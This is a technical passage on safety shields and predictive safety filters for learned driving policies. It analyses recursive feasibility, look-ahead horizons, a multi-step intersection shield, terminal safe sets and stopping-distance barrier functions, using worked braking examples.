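Yang and colleagues distinguish the real requirement, that the car never hit the obstacle, from the check the designer chooses, which covers a limited number of predicted states. They then define two kinds of state.

A state is initially feasible if at least one way of driving from it satisfies the check. Under the five-step check, the car's state is initially feasible at 9 meters but not at 7 meters.

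A state is endlessly feasible if it is initially feasible and every later state is too, whichever controls the car applies from those that satisfy the check. This definition is demanding because it covers every admissible control. Yang and colleagues require this because the choice among admissible controls depends on the objective, and the guarantee should hold for any objective. In a shield, the choice depends on what the policy proposes, and a learned policy may propose anything. Consider a car 30 meters from the obstacle at 20 meters per second, with a one-step check. The car can stop in time, and a sensible policy would stop it. But the check would also admit a policy that holds its speed until it crashes, so the state is not endlessly feasible.

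If every initially feasible state is also endlessly feasible, the check has recursive feasibility, which means that a car starting in a feasible state and applying only admissible controls will always have another admissible control available. This property is useful because initial feasibility is much easier to test. Testing it requires solving one quadratic program, whereas testing endless feasibility would require following every admissible control through every future step.

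Endless feasibility can also be defined for a single policy, in which case only that policy has to keep satisfying the check. The 30-meter state meets this requirement for the sensible policy but not for the other. The result depends on both the policy and the check, so it may no longer hold after the policy is retrained.

The same failure occurs in model predictive control, where a controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first control of the plan and then plans again. In a simulation in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a controller with a five-step plan found a solution in each of its first five planning cycles. By the fifth, the plan's last state lay on the edge of the permitted region, and in the sixth no control could keep the system inside.

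Yang and colleagues traced how such a controller fails in the braking task, again planning five steps ahead. Early in the approach, the car departs from its own plans because each new plan includes a constraint that the previous one left out. By the time the car follows its plans again, it is braking as hard as it can and cannot avoid the crash.

Published driving shields often leave this gap open. Wang and Althoff surveyed safe learning methods for automated vehicles. Among the shields for continuous controls that came with a guarantee, they found two that guaranteed safety for one time step, two that guaranteed it for the planning horizon, and none with a hard guarantee for unlimited time. The shield of Kochdumper and colleagues, one of the two that cover the horizon, had no collisions in simulation. A shield can therefore do well without the stronger guarantee, but such a record depends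 on traffic and a policy that seldom bring the car close to a state where it can no longer avoid a collision.

### What adding steps does

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about checks of different strengths. They call check A weaker than check B if every policy that satisfies B also satisfies A. A five-step check is weaker than a ten-step check, and both are weaker than the full requirement of a safe distance at every future step.

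Write I₅ and I₁₀ for the sets of initially feasible states under the two checks, and E₅ and E₁₀ for the sets of endlessly feasible ones. Let S be the set of states from which the car can stay safe forever if it drives well enough. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the theorem gives

E₅ ⊆ E₁₀ ⊆ S ⊆ I₁₀ ⊆ I₅.

Checking more steps ahead shrinks the set of states that look acceptable and enlarges the set from which the check alone keeps the car safe. The first set contains S, the set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, and the second lies inside S, so both get closer to S as the shield looks further ahead.

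A longer check imposes more conditions, so fewer states pass it. But a state in S passes a check of any length, because from there the car can satisfy the conditions forever.

For the left half, suppose the car starts in a state in E₅. It can stay safe from there, so the state is in S and passes the ten-step check. Any control that the ten-step check admits also passes the five-step check, so by the definition of E₅ it leads to another state in E₅. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car always has a control that passes the ten-step check.

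In the braking model, if the car starts with enough room to stop, an n-step check guarantees its safety at speeds up to n − 1 meters per second. The limit is 9 meters per second for ten steps and 4 for five. For one step it is 0, so the guarantee covers only a stationary car.

The limit is n − 1 rather than n because the first predicted step uses the proposed control, leaving only the rest for braking. At 20 meters per second, a 20-step check rejects every state in which a crash is already certain, but it can still let the car enter one. For example, suppose a car is 22.95 meters from an obstacle and its policy proposes to hold speed. One step at full speed and 19 of full braking cover 22.9 meters, so the proposal passes. After that first step, the car is 20.95 meters from the obstacle, 5 centimeters less than it needs to stop. A 21-step check would have rejected the proposal.

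### Checks stricter than the requirement

The theorem covers only checks weaker than the full requirement. Engineers also use stricter ones, for instance by adding a buffer to the required gap, and Yang and colleagues remark that half of the ordering can then fail. A stricter check still has fewer initially feasible states, but it need not have fewer endlessly feasible ones, because endless feasibility depends on every control the check admits. Even if every control that passes a very strict check keeps the car in feasible states, the additional controls that a somewhat looser check admits may not.

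In the braking model, for example, two rules both require that the car always be able to stop before the obstacle. The looser rule also requires the next predicted distance to the obstacle to be at least 5 meters, and the stricter rule requires this of every future distance. A car 11 meters away and moving at 10 meters per second needs 5.5 meters to stop. Under the stricter rule, it can stop 5.5 meters from the obstacle, half a meter more than required. Every control this rule allows leaves the car able to keep obeying it, so the state is endlessly feasible.

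Under the looser rule, the policy may hold its speed until the car is 6 meters from the obstacle. The car then has to brake hard, after which it is 5 meters away and moving at 9 meters per second or slightly more. Whatever it does next, the following distance will be at most 4.1 meters, so no control is admissible and the program is infeasible, even though full braking would still stop the car before the obstacle.

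Infeasibility therefore means different things under different checks. If a check weaker than the full requirement has no solution, a crash is certain in the model, but a stricter check can have no solution while the car is still safe. Yang and colleagues simulated a unicycle (a simplified vehicle that can accelerate and turn) passing a round obstacle. Under a strict barrier function, some runs that started from infeasible states still avoided the obstacle.

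### Experiments with different horizons

To see how far the sets are from S in practice, Yang and colleagues simulated the braking car with look-ahead horizons from n = 2 to n = 10. The driver was a model predictive controller that minimized the sum of squared accelerations over ten steps, so it braked as gently as its constraints allowed. They ran an episode from each starting state and recorded whether the controller's program had a solution at the start and whether it had one at every later step. They compared the results with a boundary for S calculated from constant full braking.

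With short horizons, the controller accepted many states outside S because the coming collision lay beyond its horizon. It also crashed from some states inside S, where a car that braked in time would have stopped. As the horizon grew, the accepted region shrank and the safe region expanded, and at n = 10 both were almost identical to S. In the unicycle runs, where the vehicle started at 1 meter per second, short horizons also led to collisions, and longer ones made more starting positions safe.

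The safe regions in these plots describe the controller, not the check. They show where a controller that favors gentle braking stays safe, which can be a larger region than the set of endlessly feasible states. The plots may overstate how safe a shield would be, since a learned policy can propose controls that use up the available room faster than this controller would.

Ten states sufficed in the braking task because they cover one second, which is how long these brakes take to stop a car from 10 meters per second. At that speed, the ten-step check and a full stop both require 5.5 meters. At higher speeds, a full stop takes more distance than the check requires, by 0.3 meters at 12 meters per second, 1.5 at 15 and 5.5 at 20. The near-perfect match at n = 10 implies that the tested speeds did not go far above 10 meters per second.

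The result doesn't support a horizon of ten steps as a general rule. In this model, a shield needs one step for each tenth of a second of braking time, plus one for the proposed control. That is 11 steps at 10 meters per second, 21 at 20 and 31 at 30. With brakes half as strong, it needs nearly twice as many.

Yang and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning policies under the ten-step check. After 10 training iterations, the policy stayed safe from only a small region of starting states, and cars that started fast crashed. After 10,000 iterations, that region was close to the model predictive controller's. An adequate check does not make a half-trained policy safe unless something enforces it. A shield enforces the check, which removes this source of failure and leaves the horizon's length as the main concern in this task.

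### When one step is enough

One-step checks remain popular for good reasons, including that they need less computation. With eight nearby vehicles, the shield has eight safety constraints if it checks one predicted state and 160 if it checks 20. With the car's physical limits included, this raises the maximum number of constraint sets in Goel's exact search from 79 to 13,531, even if the current control is the only unknown. Linearization errors also build up over a long prediction, since each predicted state is the starting point for the next.

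Updating commands quickly can matter more than predicting far ahead. *Layered Safety* (2026) describes trials in which a four-legged robot had to avoid rolling balls. In one comparison, a predictive filter failed all ten attempts because it updated its commands too slowly. A faster filter without the long prediction was more robust but took less efficient paths.

A short horizon also requires fewer guesses about other drivers. Suppose a neighboring car may accelerate or brake at up to 5 meters per second squared. A tenth of a second from now, it could be up to 2.5 centimeters ahead of or behind where a constant-speed forecast places it. After two seconds, the difference could be up to 10 meters. Wang and Althoff therefore consider worst-case assumptions about other vehicles suitable for short horizons and impractical for long ones.

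The braking failure came from combining a short horizon with a margin that ignores speed. If the margin is instead the distance left after a full stop, one predicted state is enough, because the margin then depends on the next speed, which the current acceleration affects immediately. For example, if the car is 22 meters away and moving at 20 meters per second, its next distance will be 20 meters. In the model, the car can stop within that distance only if its next speed is at most 19.5 meters per second, so a shield would replace a proposal to hold speed with braking at 5 meters per second squared.

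Yang and colleagues prove in general that a check has recursive feasibility if it requires the current state to be safe and the next one to be in S. When they gave their controller a stopping-distance constraint of this kind, its accepted region and its safe region both matched S. With the plain distance check, this had required a horizon of ten states.

The filter has to test the margin on the next state rather than the current one. Some filters take over only when the car reaches the boundary of the states in which a crash is unavoidable. Because the computer acts once per cycle, the car can cross that boundary between two decisions. In simulations reported in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), a filter of this type kept 5 to 11 of 100 runs safe, depending on the length of the time step. Enlarging the unsafe set by one step raised this to between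 67 and 89.

A stopping-distance margin still depends on prediction, because its formula assumes that the brakes work as specified and that the obstacle stays still for the two seconds the car takes to stop. If the obstacle is another car, the formula has to include an assumption about how that car will move, which brings back the uncertainty that made long horizons difficult.

The way the shield enforces the margin can also make the quadratic program infeasible. In a cruise-control example in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020), a barrier function that imposed a minimum braking distance conflicted with the limits on the car's acceleration.

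Finding a suitable margin is also harder away from a straight road. No formula for S was available even for the unicycle, so Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the vehicle's worst future margin. The resulting safe region was close to that of a long horizon, but a margin estimated by a network carries no strict guarantee because the network makes approximation errors. At an intersection, braking to a stop may be unsafe because it can leave the car in the path of crossing traffic. Wang and Althoff say that one published intersection shield has no valid guarantee because it assumes that braking is always safe.

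## Building a multi-step shield for an intersection

The left-turn system of Guan and colleagues has a shield that checks five predicted states, or half a second of driving. If the proposed control u0 keeps every safety margin at zero or more in all five states, the car applies it. Otherwise the shield solves:

minimize (u − u0)ᵀ(u − u0)

subject to g_e(x_i) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, 5 and every constraint e.

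Here x_i is the i-th predicted state and g_e is the safety margin of constraint e.

Guan and colleagues trained the policy over a longer horizon of 25 predicted steps, or 2.5 seconds. A well-trained policy should therefore slow down for a conflict long before the shield can detect it, so the shield's remaining job is to correct the policy's errors at short range.

The objective has no explicit weights, so the units determine how much each control counts. The vehicle model uses radians for steering and meters per second squared for acceleration. A related simulation environment for the same kind of junction, Guan's *endtoend.py* (2020), lets the front wheels turn about 0.4 radians either way and the acceleration range from about −4 to 2. Turning the wheels from straight ahead to their limit therefore adds only about as much to the objective as changing the acceleration by 0.4 meters per second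 squared. A shield built exactly as published would be strongly biased toward steering over braking, unless its designer first divided each control by its range.

### Circles, road edges and a red light

The distance between two rectangles depends on which corners or sides are closest, and this changes as the cars turn. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by covering each vehicle with two circles of 2.5 meters radius, one toward the front and one toward the rear. Each circle on the car must have its center at least 5 meters from the center of each circle on a neighbor, so there are four distance constraints per neighbor for each predicted state.

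(The published formula compares the squared distance with an unsquared safe distance. Read literally, it would require only √5, or about 2.24 meters, between centers, so the safe distance presumably has to be squared too.)

The circles are larger than necessary to cover a car. Two circles with a radius of 1.77 meters would cover one 5 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, and two cars driving side by side in the middle of adjacent 3.75-meter lanes break the 5-meter rule. *endtoend.py* places the circle centers 1.25 meters from the middle of a car that size, which is half the difference between its length and width. It counts a violation only when circle centers on different cars come within 2.5 meters of each other, and uses 3.5 meters for the training penalty. The 2.5-meter limit corresponds to circles as wide as the car, which leave its corners uncovered.

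Each of the car's two circle centers must stay at least 2.5 meters from the nearest point on the road edge. This adds two constraints per predicted state.

Guan and colleagues handle a red light by placing two virtual cars on the stop line, so that the ordinary distance constraints hold the car back. In *endtoend.py*, the virtual cars stand still and also appear when the light is yellow. They disappear once the car has crossed the line, because they could interfere with it in the junction. This method avoids a separate constraint for the stop line, but it introduces distance constraints without warning. A car approaching at 8 meters per second when the light changes may have no control that satisfies them.

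The system tracks eight vehicles during a left turn, two from each of four streams: cars making the same turn, cars going straight from the same approach, oncoming cars going straight and oncoming cars turning right. In *endtoend.py*, the virtual cars take places in this list, and a stationary dummy car 20 or 30 meters outside the junction fills any place left over. The number of vehicle constraints is therefore always the same:

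8 vehicles × 4 distances × 5 states = 160.

The road edges add 10 constraints and the limits on steering and acceleration add 4, for a total of 174 constraints on two unknowns. Goel's exact search would have to try up to 15,226 sets of constraints.

A fixed list also leaves out the third car in any stream. *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient* (Guan, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the list with a network that condenses any number of road users into a fixed-length summary, giving more weight to the more important ones. A policy can work from such a summary, but a shield with these constraints needs the distance to each vehicle separately, so each additional vehicle would add 20 constraints.

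### What the design leaves open

An engineer who wanted to rebuild the shield would have to make three decisions that the 2021 paper does not settle.

The program chooses one control, but predicting five states also requires the controls that follow it. Guan and colleagues use the same symbols for predicted states in two other problems. In the training problem, the policy supplies every control, and in the underlying planning problem, the optimizer chooses them all. The notation therefore leaves unclear where the shield's later controls come from.

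They also call the program quadratic, although its constraints are not linear. The car has to stay outside circles, and a nonlinear vehicle model predicts its position from the controls. A quadratic-program solver needs linear approximations of both the circle constraints and the model.

Finally, the published procedure has the car apply the nearest control that passes, but it includes no step for when none does.

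### Linear constraints over several states

We can extend the linear constraint from one predicted state to five once we know how the shield's control affects each state. Let A_i and B_i be matrices of the vehicle model's partial derivatives at the i-th predicted state. A_i gives the change in the next state per unit change in the current state, and B_i gives the change per unit change in the control. The sensitivity S_i is the change in the i-th predicted state per unit change in u. S_0 is zero because u cannot change the measured state.

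Suppose that under a trial control ū, one of the car's circles has its center at p̄ in the i-th predicted state, and a neighbor's circle has its center at c. Let n be the unit vector from c toward p̄, and let r be the required 5 meters. The linear constraint is aᵀu ≥ b, with

a = S_iᵀC_iᵀn

b = r − nᵀ(p̄ − c) + aᵀū.

The matrix C_i converts a change in the car's state into a movement of the circle's center. It accounts for changes in heading because a circle 1.25 meters ahead of the car's middle swings sideways when the car turns.

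The vehicle model of Guan and colleagues has the same one-step delay as the braking model, for both steering and acceleration. Of the 170 distance constraints, the 34 on the first predicted state therefore have zero coefficients on both controls.

Linear approximations are accurate over half a second but poor over the policy's 2.5 seconds. Suppose a car with the published wheelbase of 2.65 meters drives at 8 meters per second with its front wheels turned to 0.2 radians. If the tires don't slip, the car moves 3.94 meters forward and 0.61 meters to the side in half a second. A model linearized around driving straight predicts 4.00 and 0.60 meters. After 2.5 seconds, the car is 13.1 meters forward and 12.5 meters to the side of where it started, but the linear model predicts 20.0 and 15.1 meters, an error of more than 7 meters.

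Linearizing again around each new solution reduces the error if no round moves too far from the point where the slopes were computed. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a limit, called a trust region, in a related problem. When a robot's position lies inside an obstacle enlarged by the robot's radius, they look for the nearest point outside by solving a series of convex approximations. They then check the whole trajectory to the new target for collisions, since a safe endpoint doesn't guarantee a safe route.

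Many of the 160 vehicle constraints are nearly identical, because a neighboring car moves little in a tenth of a second. Kochdumper and colleagues merge similar constraints into one that is strict enough to imply all of them. For example, suppose x and y are controls scaled between −1 and 1, and the constraints are 1.1x + 0.7y ≤ 0.3 and 1.3x + 0.5y ≤ 0.3. The single constraint 1.2x + 0.6y ≤ 0.1 implies both. In their traffic scenarios, merging cut the average solving time by about a fifth, to 0.035 seconds, but the car reached its goal in one fewer scenario.

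### Which controls follow the first

The sensitivities depend on what the car does after the first step. It could hold the same control, follow the policy or follow a sequence that the shield optimizes.

A braking example shows how much this matters. A car drives at 8 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle and has 3.9 meters to spare beyond the required gap. Its acceleration can be anything from −4 to 2 meters per second squared. At constant speed, the car would cover 4.0 meters in five steps, which is 0.1 too many. With a₀ to a₃ as the first four accelerations and the simple braking model of the previous section, the constraint on the fifth state is

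0.04a₀ + 0.03a₁ + 0.02a₂ + 0.01a₃ ≤ −0.1.

The fifth acceleration doesn't appear, because it can only affect the sixth position. Earlier accelerations have more weight because they have longer to act.

**Holding the control constant.** If the car applies u at every step, its effect builds up:

S_{i+1} = A_i S_i + B_i.

The first term carries the effect of earlier steps forward, and the second adds the effect of applying u once more. The program has two unknowns and does not depend on the policy. In the example, all the accelerations equal a₀, so the constraint becomes 0.1a₀ ≤ −0.1 and the car must brake at 1 meter per second squared or more.

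Kochdumper and colleagues consider a constant control very restrictive and warn that in practice it often leaves the shield without a solution. A constant control excludes any maneuver that needs two different controls, such as steering around an obstacle and then straightening out. A car that holds its wheels at 0.2 radians for half a second at 8 meters per second turns through about 17 degrees. The shield may reject such a swerve close to a road edge, even though the car could straighten out in time.

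**Letting the policy continue.** In this version, the shield chooses only the first control, and the policy responds to each predicted state after that. Let K_i be the slopes of the policy's output with respect to the car's predicted state. They include the effect of that state on the tracking errors that the policy receives. The recursion is

S_1 = B_0

S_{i+1} = (A_i + B_i K_i) S_i for i ≥ 1.

The problem still has two unknowns, but the computer also has to run the policy network on the predicted states and calculate its derivatives. Guan and colleagues' network uses a smooth activation function, so these derivatives always exist.

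The correction the shield must make depends on what the policy does afterward. Suppose the policy accelerates by 1 m/s² for each meter per second the car is below a target speed of 8 m/s. It then undoes part of any braking the shield imposes, so the coefficient on a₀ falls from 0.04 to about 0.034 and the shield has to brake at 2.9 m/s². If the policy instead brakes at 2 m/s² from the next step on, the shield can allow any initial acceleration up to 0.5 m/s².

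This version matches the training, so a policy that satisfied its training constraints exactly would never trigger the shield. By contrast, a shield that assumes a constant control might override a sound plan to brake slightly later. The drawback is that the check now relies on the policy it is supposed to guard. If a faulty policy proposes a bad control, its predicted later controls may be bad too. Retraining the policy also changes which controls the shield allows.

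**Optimizing the whole sequence.** The shield can also choose all five controls, u_0 to u_4, and apply only the first. Each control u_j then has its own sensitivity for every later state:

S_{j+1,j} = B_j

S_{i+1,j} = A_i S_{i,j} for i > j.

Each constraint becomes a sum of terms a_jᵀu_j, which must be at least b. The objective still measures only how far u_0 is from the proposal. The remaining controls need only form a safe continuation, and several sequences may do this. A small penalty on the later controls makes the solution unique, although it can move the first control slightly away from the nearest admissible one.

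This program has 10 unknowns and 190 constraints: 160 for vehicles, 10 for road edges and 20 for control limits. There are more than a quadrillion ways to choose ten of the constraints, so Goel's search is no longer practical and the shield needs a general solver. In the braking example, full braking after the first step saves enough distance that the shield would accept any initial acceleration up to the maximum of 2.

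| Controls after the first | Unknowns | Highest admissible first acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 2 | −1.0 |
| Policy that restores 8 m/s | 2 | −2.9 |
| Policy that brakes at 2 m/s² | 2 | 0.5 |
| Free choice | 10 | 2.0 (the car's limit) |

Before linearization, optimizing the control sequence always gives the largest admissible set, because the possible sequences include holding the control constant and, if the policy's output respects the control limits, following the policy. The admissible set from holding the control constant need not contain the one from following the policy, or vice versa.

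A compromise is to allow the control to change only once or twice. For their driving tests, Kochdumper and colleagues split a 0.8-second horizon into two parts, each with its own constant reference control, and added a feedback law to counteract disturbances. On a small example system, two constant segments let the system reach a larger set of states than controls that followed a quadratic curve over time. However, the sudden change between segments can be uncomfortable for passengers.

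For a horizon as short as half a second, optimizing the sequence of controls seems the best choice if the solver is reliably fast enough. The shield then does not reject a control because of an arbitrary assumption about the next ones, and its decision does not depend on the policy. However, it can accept a bad control because hard braking could still follow, so the car must be ready to brake hard in the next cycle.

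### Predicting other road users

The constraints also depend on the future positions of the other vehicles. Guan and colleagues predict one path for each, at constant speed and a constant turning rate. Outside the junction the turning rate is zero. Inside, it is the vehicle's speed divided by 26.875 meters for a left turn and by 15.625 meters for a right turn. These distances are the radii of quarter circles that join the middle of one lane to the middle of another at this junction.

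Predicting a single path for each neighbor is convenient for the quadratic program because the prediction doesn't depend on what the shielded car does, so the neighbor's position enters the constraint as a fixed point. The prediction does require knowing each vehicle's route. *endtoend.py* gets the route from the traffic simulator, but on a real road the car would have to infer it from the other vehicle's lane, turn signal or movement.

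Predicting the wrong route for another car causes a modest error within the shield's horizon but a much larger one over the policy's training horizon. If an oncoming car at 8 meters per second goes straight when the model expects a right turn, the prediction is off by about half a meter to the side after half a second. After 2.5 seconds, it is off by 11 meters to the side and 5 meters along the road.

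In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff check safety by calculating all the space that each other vehicle could occupy, given its physical limits and the traffic rules. On a highway, for instance, this set excludes driving backward. A planned motion passes only if the car's own space never overlaps with any of these sets. They reject checking against a most likely path because a collision can still happen when another driver departs from it.

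A rough version of this idea fits easily into the linear constraints. If a neighbor can accelerate in any direction at up to α, then after t seconds it is within ½αt² of where a constant-velocity forecast places it. The shield can add this distance to r and leave the rest of the constraint unchanged. With α at 5 meters per second squared, the required 5 meters between centers grows as follows:

| Predicted state | Time | Required distance |
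|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 5.03 m |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 5.10 m |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 5.23 m |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 5.40 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 5.63 m |

Only b changes, so the program gets no larger. (A complete version would also allow for the neighbor's rotation, which moves its two circles.) After 2.5 seconds, however, the addition would be 15.6 meters, more than the width of four lanes. The shield can use traffic rules to shrink such a set by removing the parts that no driver may legally enter. At a junction, the remaining set can have an awkward shape, because an oncoming driver may be allowed either to continue straight or to turn right. The shield then needs constraints for each branch or a simpler shape that encloses them all.

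Trimming the set to legal movements also weakens the guarantee, which no longer covers a driver who runs a red light. Krasowski and colleagues define a car as safe if it does not cause a collision, which is a weaker condition than never being in one. Including drivers who run red lights protects against more accidents but leaves less room for the turn.

Set-based methods also cover whole time intervals, whereas the shield of Guan and colleagues checks five separate instants. At a combined speed of 18 meters per second, two cars move 1.8 meters relative to each other between checks. If they pass in a straight line and are exactly 5 meters apart at two successive checks, they come at most about 8 centimeters closer in between. With circles this large, forecast errors matter far more than the gaps between checks.

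The car's own position is uncertain too. Kochdumper and colleagues used recorded drives of a small racing car to estimate the possible modeling and measurement errors, then enlarged the obstacles to account for them. In the linear constraints, enlarging the obstacles would again mean increasing r.

### What half a second can cover

A car that brakes at 10 meters per second squared loses 5 meters per second in half a second, so it can stop within the shield's horizon only from 5 meters per second (18 kilometers per hour) or less. The braking model's five-step guarantee is slightly weaker, at 4 meters per second. At a braking limit of 4 meters per second squared, as in *endtoend.py*'s acceleration range, the car can stop in that time only from 2 meters per second or less.

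The target speed in *endtoend.py* is 8 meters per second. A car that brakes from this speed at 10 meters per second squared is still moving at 3 meters per second after half a second and needs 0.45 meters more to stop. If it brakes at 4, it is still moving at 6 and needs 4.5 meters more. The car in the braking example had 3.9 meters to spare but needed about 8 to stop, so it was certain to violate its required gap. Every version of the shield still found an admissible control for it, but the program would be infeasible one cycle later whichever control the car applied.

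Checking the policy's full 25 steps would cover a stop from 8 meters per second even with the weaker brakes. It would also raise the number of vehicle constraints to 800 and, if the shield optimizes the sequence, the number of unknowns to 50. A modern solver might manage that, but predictions that far ahead would be much less reliable. Holding the control constant would also make little sense, since a car that keeps its wheels at 0.2 radians for 2.5 seconds at 8 meters per second turns through almost 90 degrees.

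A half-second horizon is too short at a junction, even at low speed. Suppose a car enters an oncoming lane at 3 meters per second, accelerating at 2 meters per second squared, while another car approaches at 10 meters per second. The cars close by less than 7 meters in half a second, so the shield does not intervene if their nearest circle centers are 15 meters apart. A 5-meter car must travel 8.75 meters to clear a 3.75-meter lane, which takes 1.8 seconds, and the oncoming car covers the 15 meters in 1.5 seconds. The turning car could stop within the shield's horizon, but that would leave it in the other car's path.

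## Staying safe after the last predicted state

A car can pass a check on its next n states and still be driving fast toward a wall just beyond the last one, unless the horizon covers a complete stop or another way out of danger.

A shield can also close the gap by requiring every plan to end in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. Alternatively, it can replace plain distance with a barrier function that already allows for braking, or simulate a backup maneuver from the next state and require every state along it to be safe. Each approach has a proof of recursive feasibility, and all the proofs rely on the shield always having at least one control already known to be admissible.

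### Ending every plan in a safe state

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a predictive safety filter that plans N controls and applies only the first. In each cycle it solves:

minimize the distance between u_0 and the proposed control

subject to, for i = 0, …, N − 1:

- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- x_i satisfies every safety constraint
- u_i is within the physical limits

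and x_N lies in the terminal safe set.

Here x_0 is the measured state and f is the prediction model. The basic version also restricts the plan to states and controls for which the model is exact.

For the car driving toward an obstacle, the simplest terminal safe set contains every state in which the car has stopped without hitting anything. Suppose N is 11, and the car is 6.9 meters from the obstacle, moving at 10 meters per second. Its policy proposes to hold speed. One step at constant speed and ten of full braking cover 6.5 meters, so the filter accepts this. One cycle later the car is 5.9 meters away, and the policy again proposes to hold speed. Stopping would again take 6.5 meters if it did, so the filter brakes at 6 meters per second squared, the gentlest braking in this step that still lets the car stop in time.

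Without a terminal condition, a five-step check accepts states in which a crash is already certain. The terminal condition prevents this by requiring every five-step plan to bring the car to a standstill by the fifth state. This keeps the car safe, but with such a short horizon the filter never lets a car that starts from rest exceed 4 meters per second.

### The stored plan and the proof

Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the known controller satisfy all constraints forever from any state in the terminal safe set. The system may leave the set again. In their simulation, a pendulum must stay between −60 and 185 degrees. The terminal safe set contains states where the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at up to 30 degrees per second, and the known controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outward will leave the set,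 but it will turn back long before it reaches either limit.

Because of this freedom, a full-length plan may exist in one cycle and not in the next. The filter therefore works as follows:

1. It looks for a plan of N steps. If one exists, it applies the first control.
2. If none exists, it looks for a plan of N − j steps, where j is the number of cycles since it last found a full-length plan.
3. If j reaches N, the system is in the terminal safe set and the known controller takes over.

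The filter starts again at step 1 in every cycle, so it returns to full-length plans as soon as it can.

Step 2 always succeeds if the model is exact. Suppose the filter found a plan with controls u_0, …, u_{N−1} and applied u_0. The car is now in x_1, and the unused controls u_1, …, u_{N−1} take it through x_2, x_3 and so on to x_N. The filter has already checked all these states, and x_N lies in the terminal safe set, so the rest of the old plan solves the problem with N − 1 steps. The same argument applies in each later cycle until the filter finds a new full-length plan or the car reaches the terminal safe set.

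If the known controller also keeps the car inside the terminal safe set, the filter never has to shorten its horizon. It can form a new full-length plan by taking the rest of the old plan and adding one step of that controller. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) prove recursive feasibility this way in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*. For a stopped car and a fixed obstacle, the extra step is to keep the brakes on.

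The proof needs a feasible first problem, a valid terminal safe set, an exact model and constraints that do not change. In traffic, the constraints do change. If an oncoming driver accelerates, a plan that was safe under the old forecast may no longer be safe. The occupancy sets that Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use would avoid this problem. As long as the driver stays within the assumed limits, each new set for a given moment lies inside the earlier one, so the old plan remains valid.

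### When the model is slightly wrong

With an imperfect model, the car arrives near x_1 instead of exactly at it. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by making the constraints stricter for later states. They scale each constraint so that its limit is 1, then lower the limit for the i-th state to 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε(1 − (√ρ)^i)/(1 − √ρ).

The designer chooses ε. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a feedback controller could bring the system back to its plan. In each step, a suitable measure of the squared deviation shrinks to at most ρ times its previous value.

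Suppose the car misses x_1 by a small amount. A feedback controller could bring it back toward the old plan, so that after i more steps the deviation is at most proportional to (√ρ)^i. Each state in the old plan is now one step closer, and its limit has loosened by ε(√ρ)^i. If the model error is small enough, the loosening covers the deviation, and the corrected plan solves the shorter problem. Such a controller has to exist, but the filter doesn't need to use it because it finds its own plan.

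The resulting theorem guarantees that if the first problem is feasible, and the probability that the model error stays within its bound at every step is at least p, the system stays safe forever with probability at least p. Here p covers all steps together, so a bound that holds with 99% probability at each separate step would not be enough.

For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger set ρ to 0.99, ε to 0.02 and N to 20, which lowers the limit for the last state by 38%. They chose these values by testing them in random simulations, so the guarantee for the pendulum depends partly on that sampling. The theorem also assumes that the safe states form a convex region with flat sides, which is true of a straight lane but not of the space around another car.

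### Barrier functions and stopping distance

A barrier function h lets a shield do without a plan. The shield requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now),

where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. With γ at 0.2, a value of 10 may fall to 8 in the next step, then to 6.4, and so on. After k steps the value is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. (The choice of γ determines how early the shield intervenes, which a later section covers.)

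This argument holds only if some control satisfies the condition in every cycle. Xu and colleagues explain that this can fail when h is only a distance, because the condition lets the distance shrink by a fixed fraction at any speed, while stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

The car driving toward an obstacle shows the failure. Its acceleration doesn't affect the next distance, so the condition must compare the next distance with the one after it. Suppose the car is moving at 20 meters per second, γ is 0.2 and the next distance will be 10 meters. The following distance must be at least 8 meters, and holding speed gives exactly 8, so the shield allows it. One cycle later, the distance must go from 8 meters to at least 6.4, which requires a speed of at most 16 meters per second. Full braking only reduces the speed to 19, so the program is infeasible. The crash was already certain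 when the shield allowed the car to hold its speed, because the car needs 21 meters to stop.

The remedy, as with the one-step check, is to subtract the stopping distance. A car that brakes steadily at 10 meters per second squared takes v/10 seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/20 meters. This gives

h = d − v²/20.

At 5 meters and 10 meters per second, h is 0, so the car should just be able to stop. But after one step of full braking in the model, it is 4 meters away at 9 meters per second, and

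h = 4 − 81/20 = −0.05.

Even the strongest braking violates the condition, so this function fails at its own boundary.

The failure occurs because the formula describes a car that slows continuously, while the model keeps the speed constant within each step. If the model included the change in speed during the step, the next distance would be 4.05 meters and h would stay at 0.

To match the simpler model, we can subtract another v/20:

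h = d − v²/20 − v/20.

Now h is 0 at 5.5 meters and 10 meters per second. After full braking it is 4.5 − 4.05 − 0.45, which is still 0. The same happens at any speed v of at least 1 meter per second:

h(next) = (d − 0.1v) − (v − 1)²/20 − (v − 1)/20 = d − v²/20 − v/20 = h(now).

The formula is exact at whole-number speeds in meters per second, but up to 1.25 centimeters too short between them. At 0.5 meters per second, for example, h is 0 when the car is 3.75 centimeters away, but the car covers 5 centimeters before the model registers the lower speed. This error hardly matters on the road, but it can still leave the quadratic program without a solution at the last moment. Subtracting v/10 instead of v/20 removes the error and adds half a meter to the required distance at 10 meters per second. Alternatively, the shield could simulate the stop and add up the distance.

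### A prediction as a barrier function

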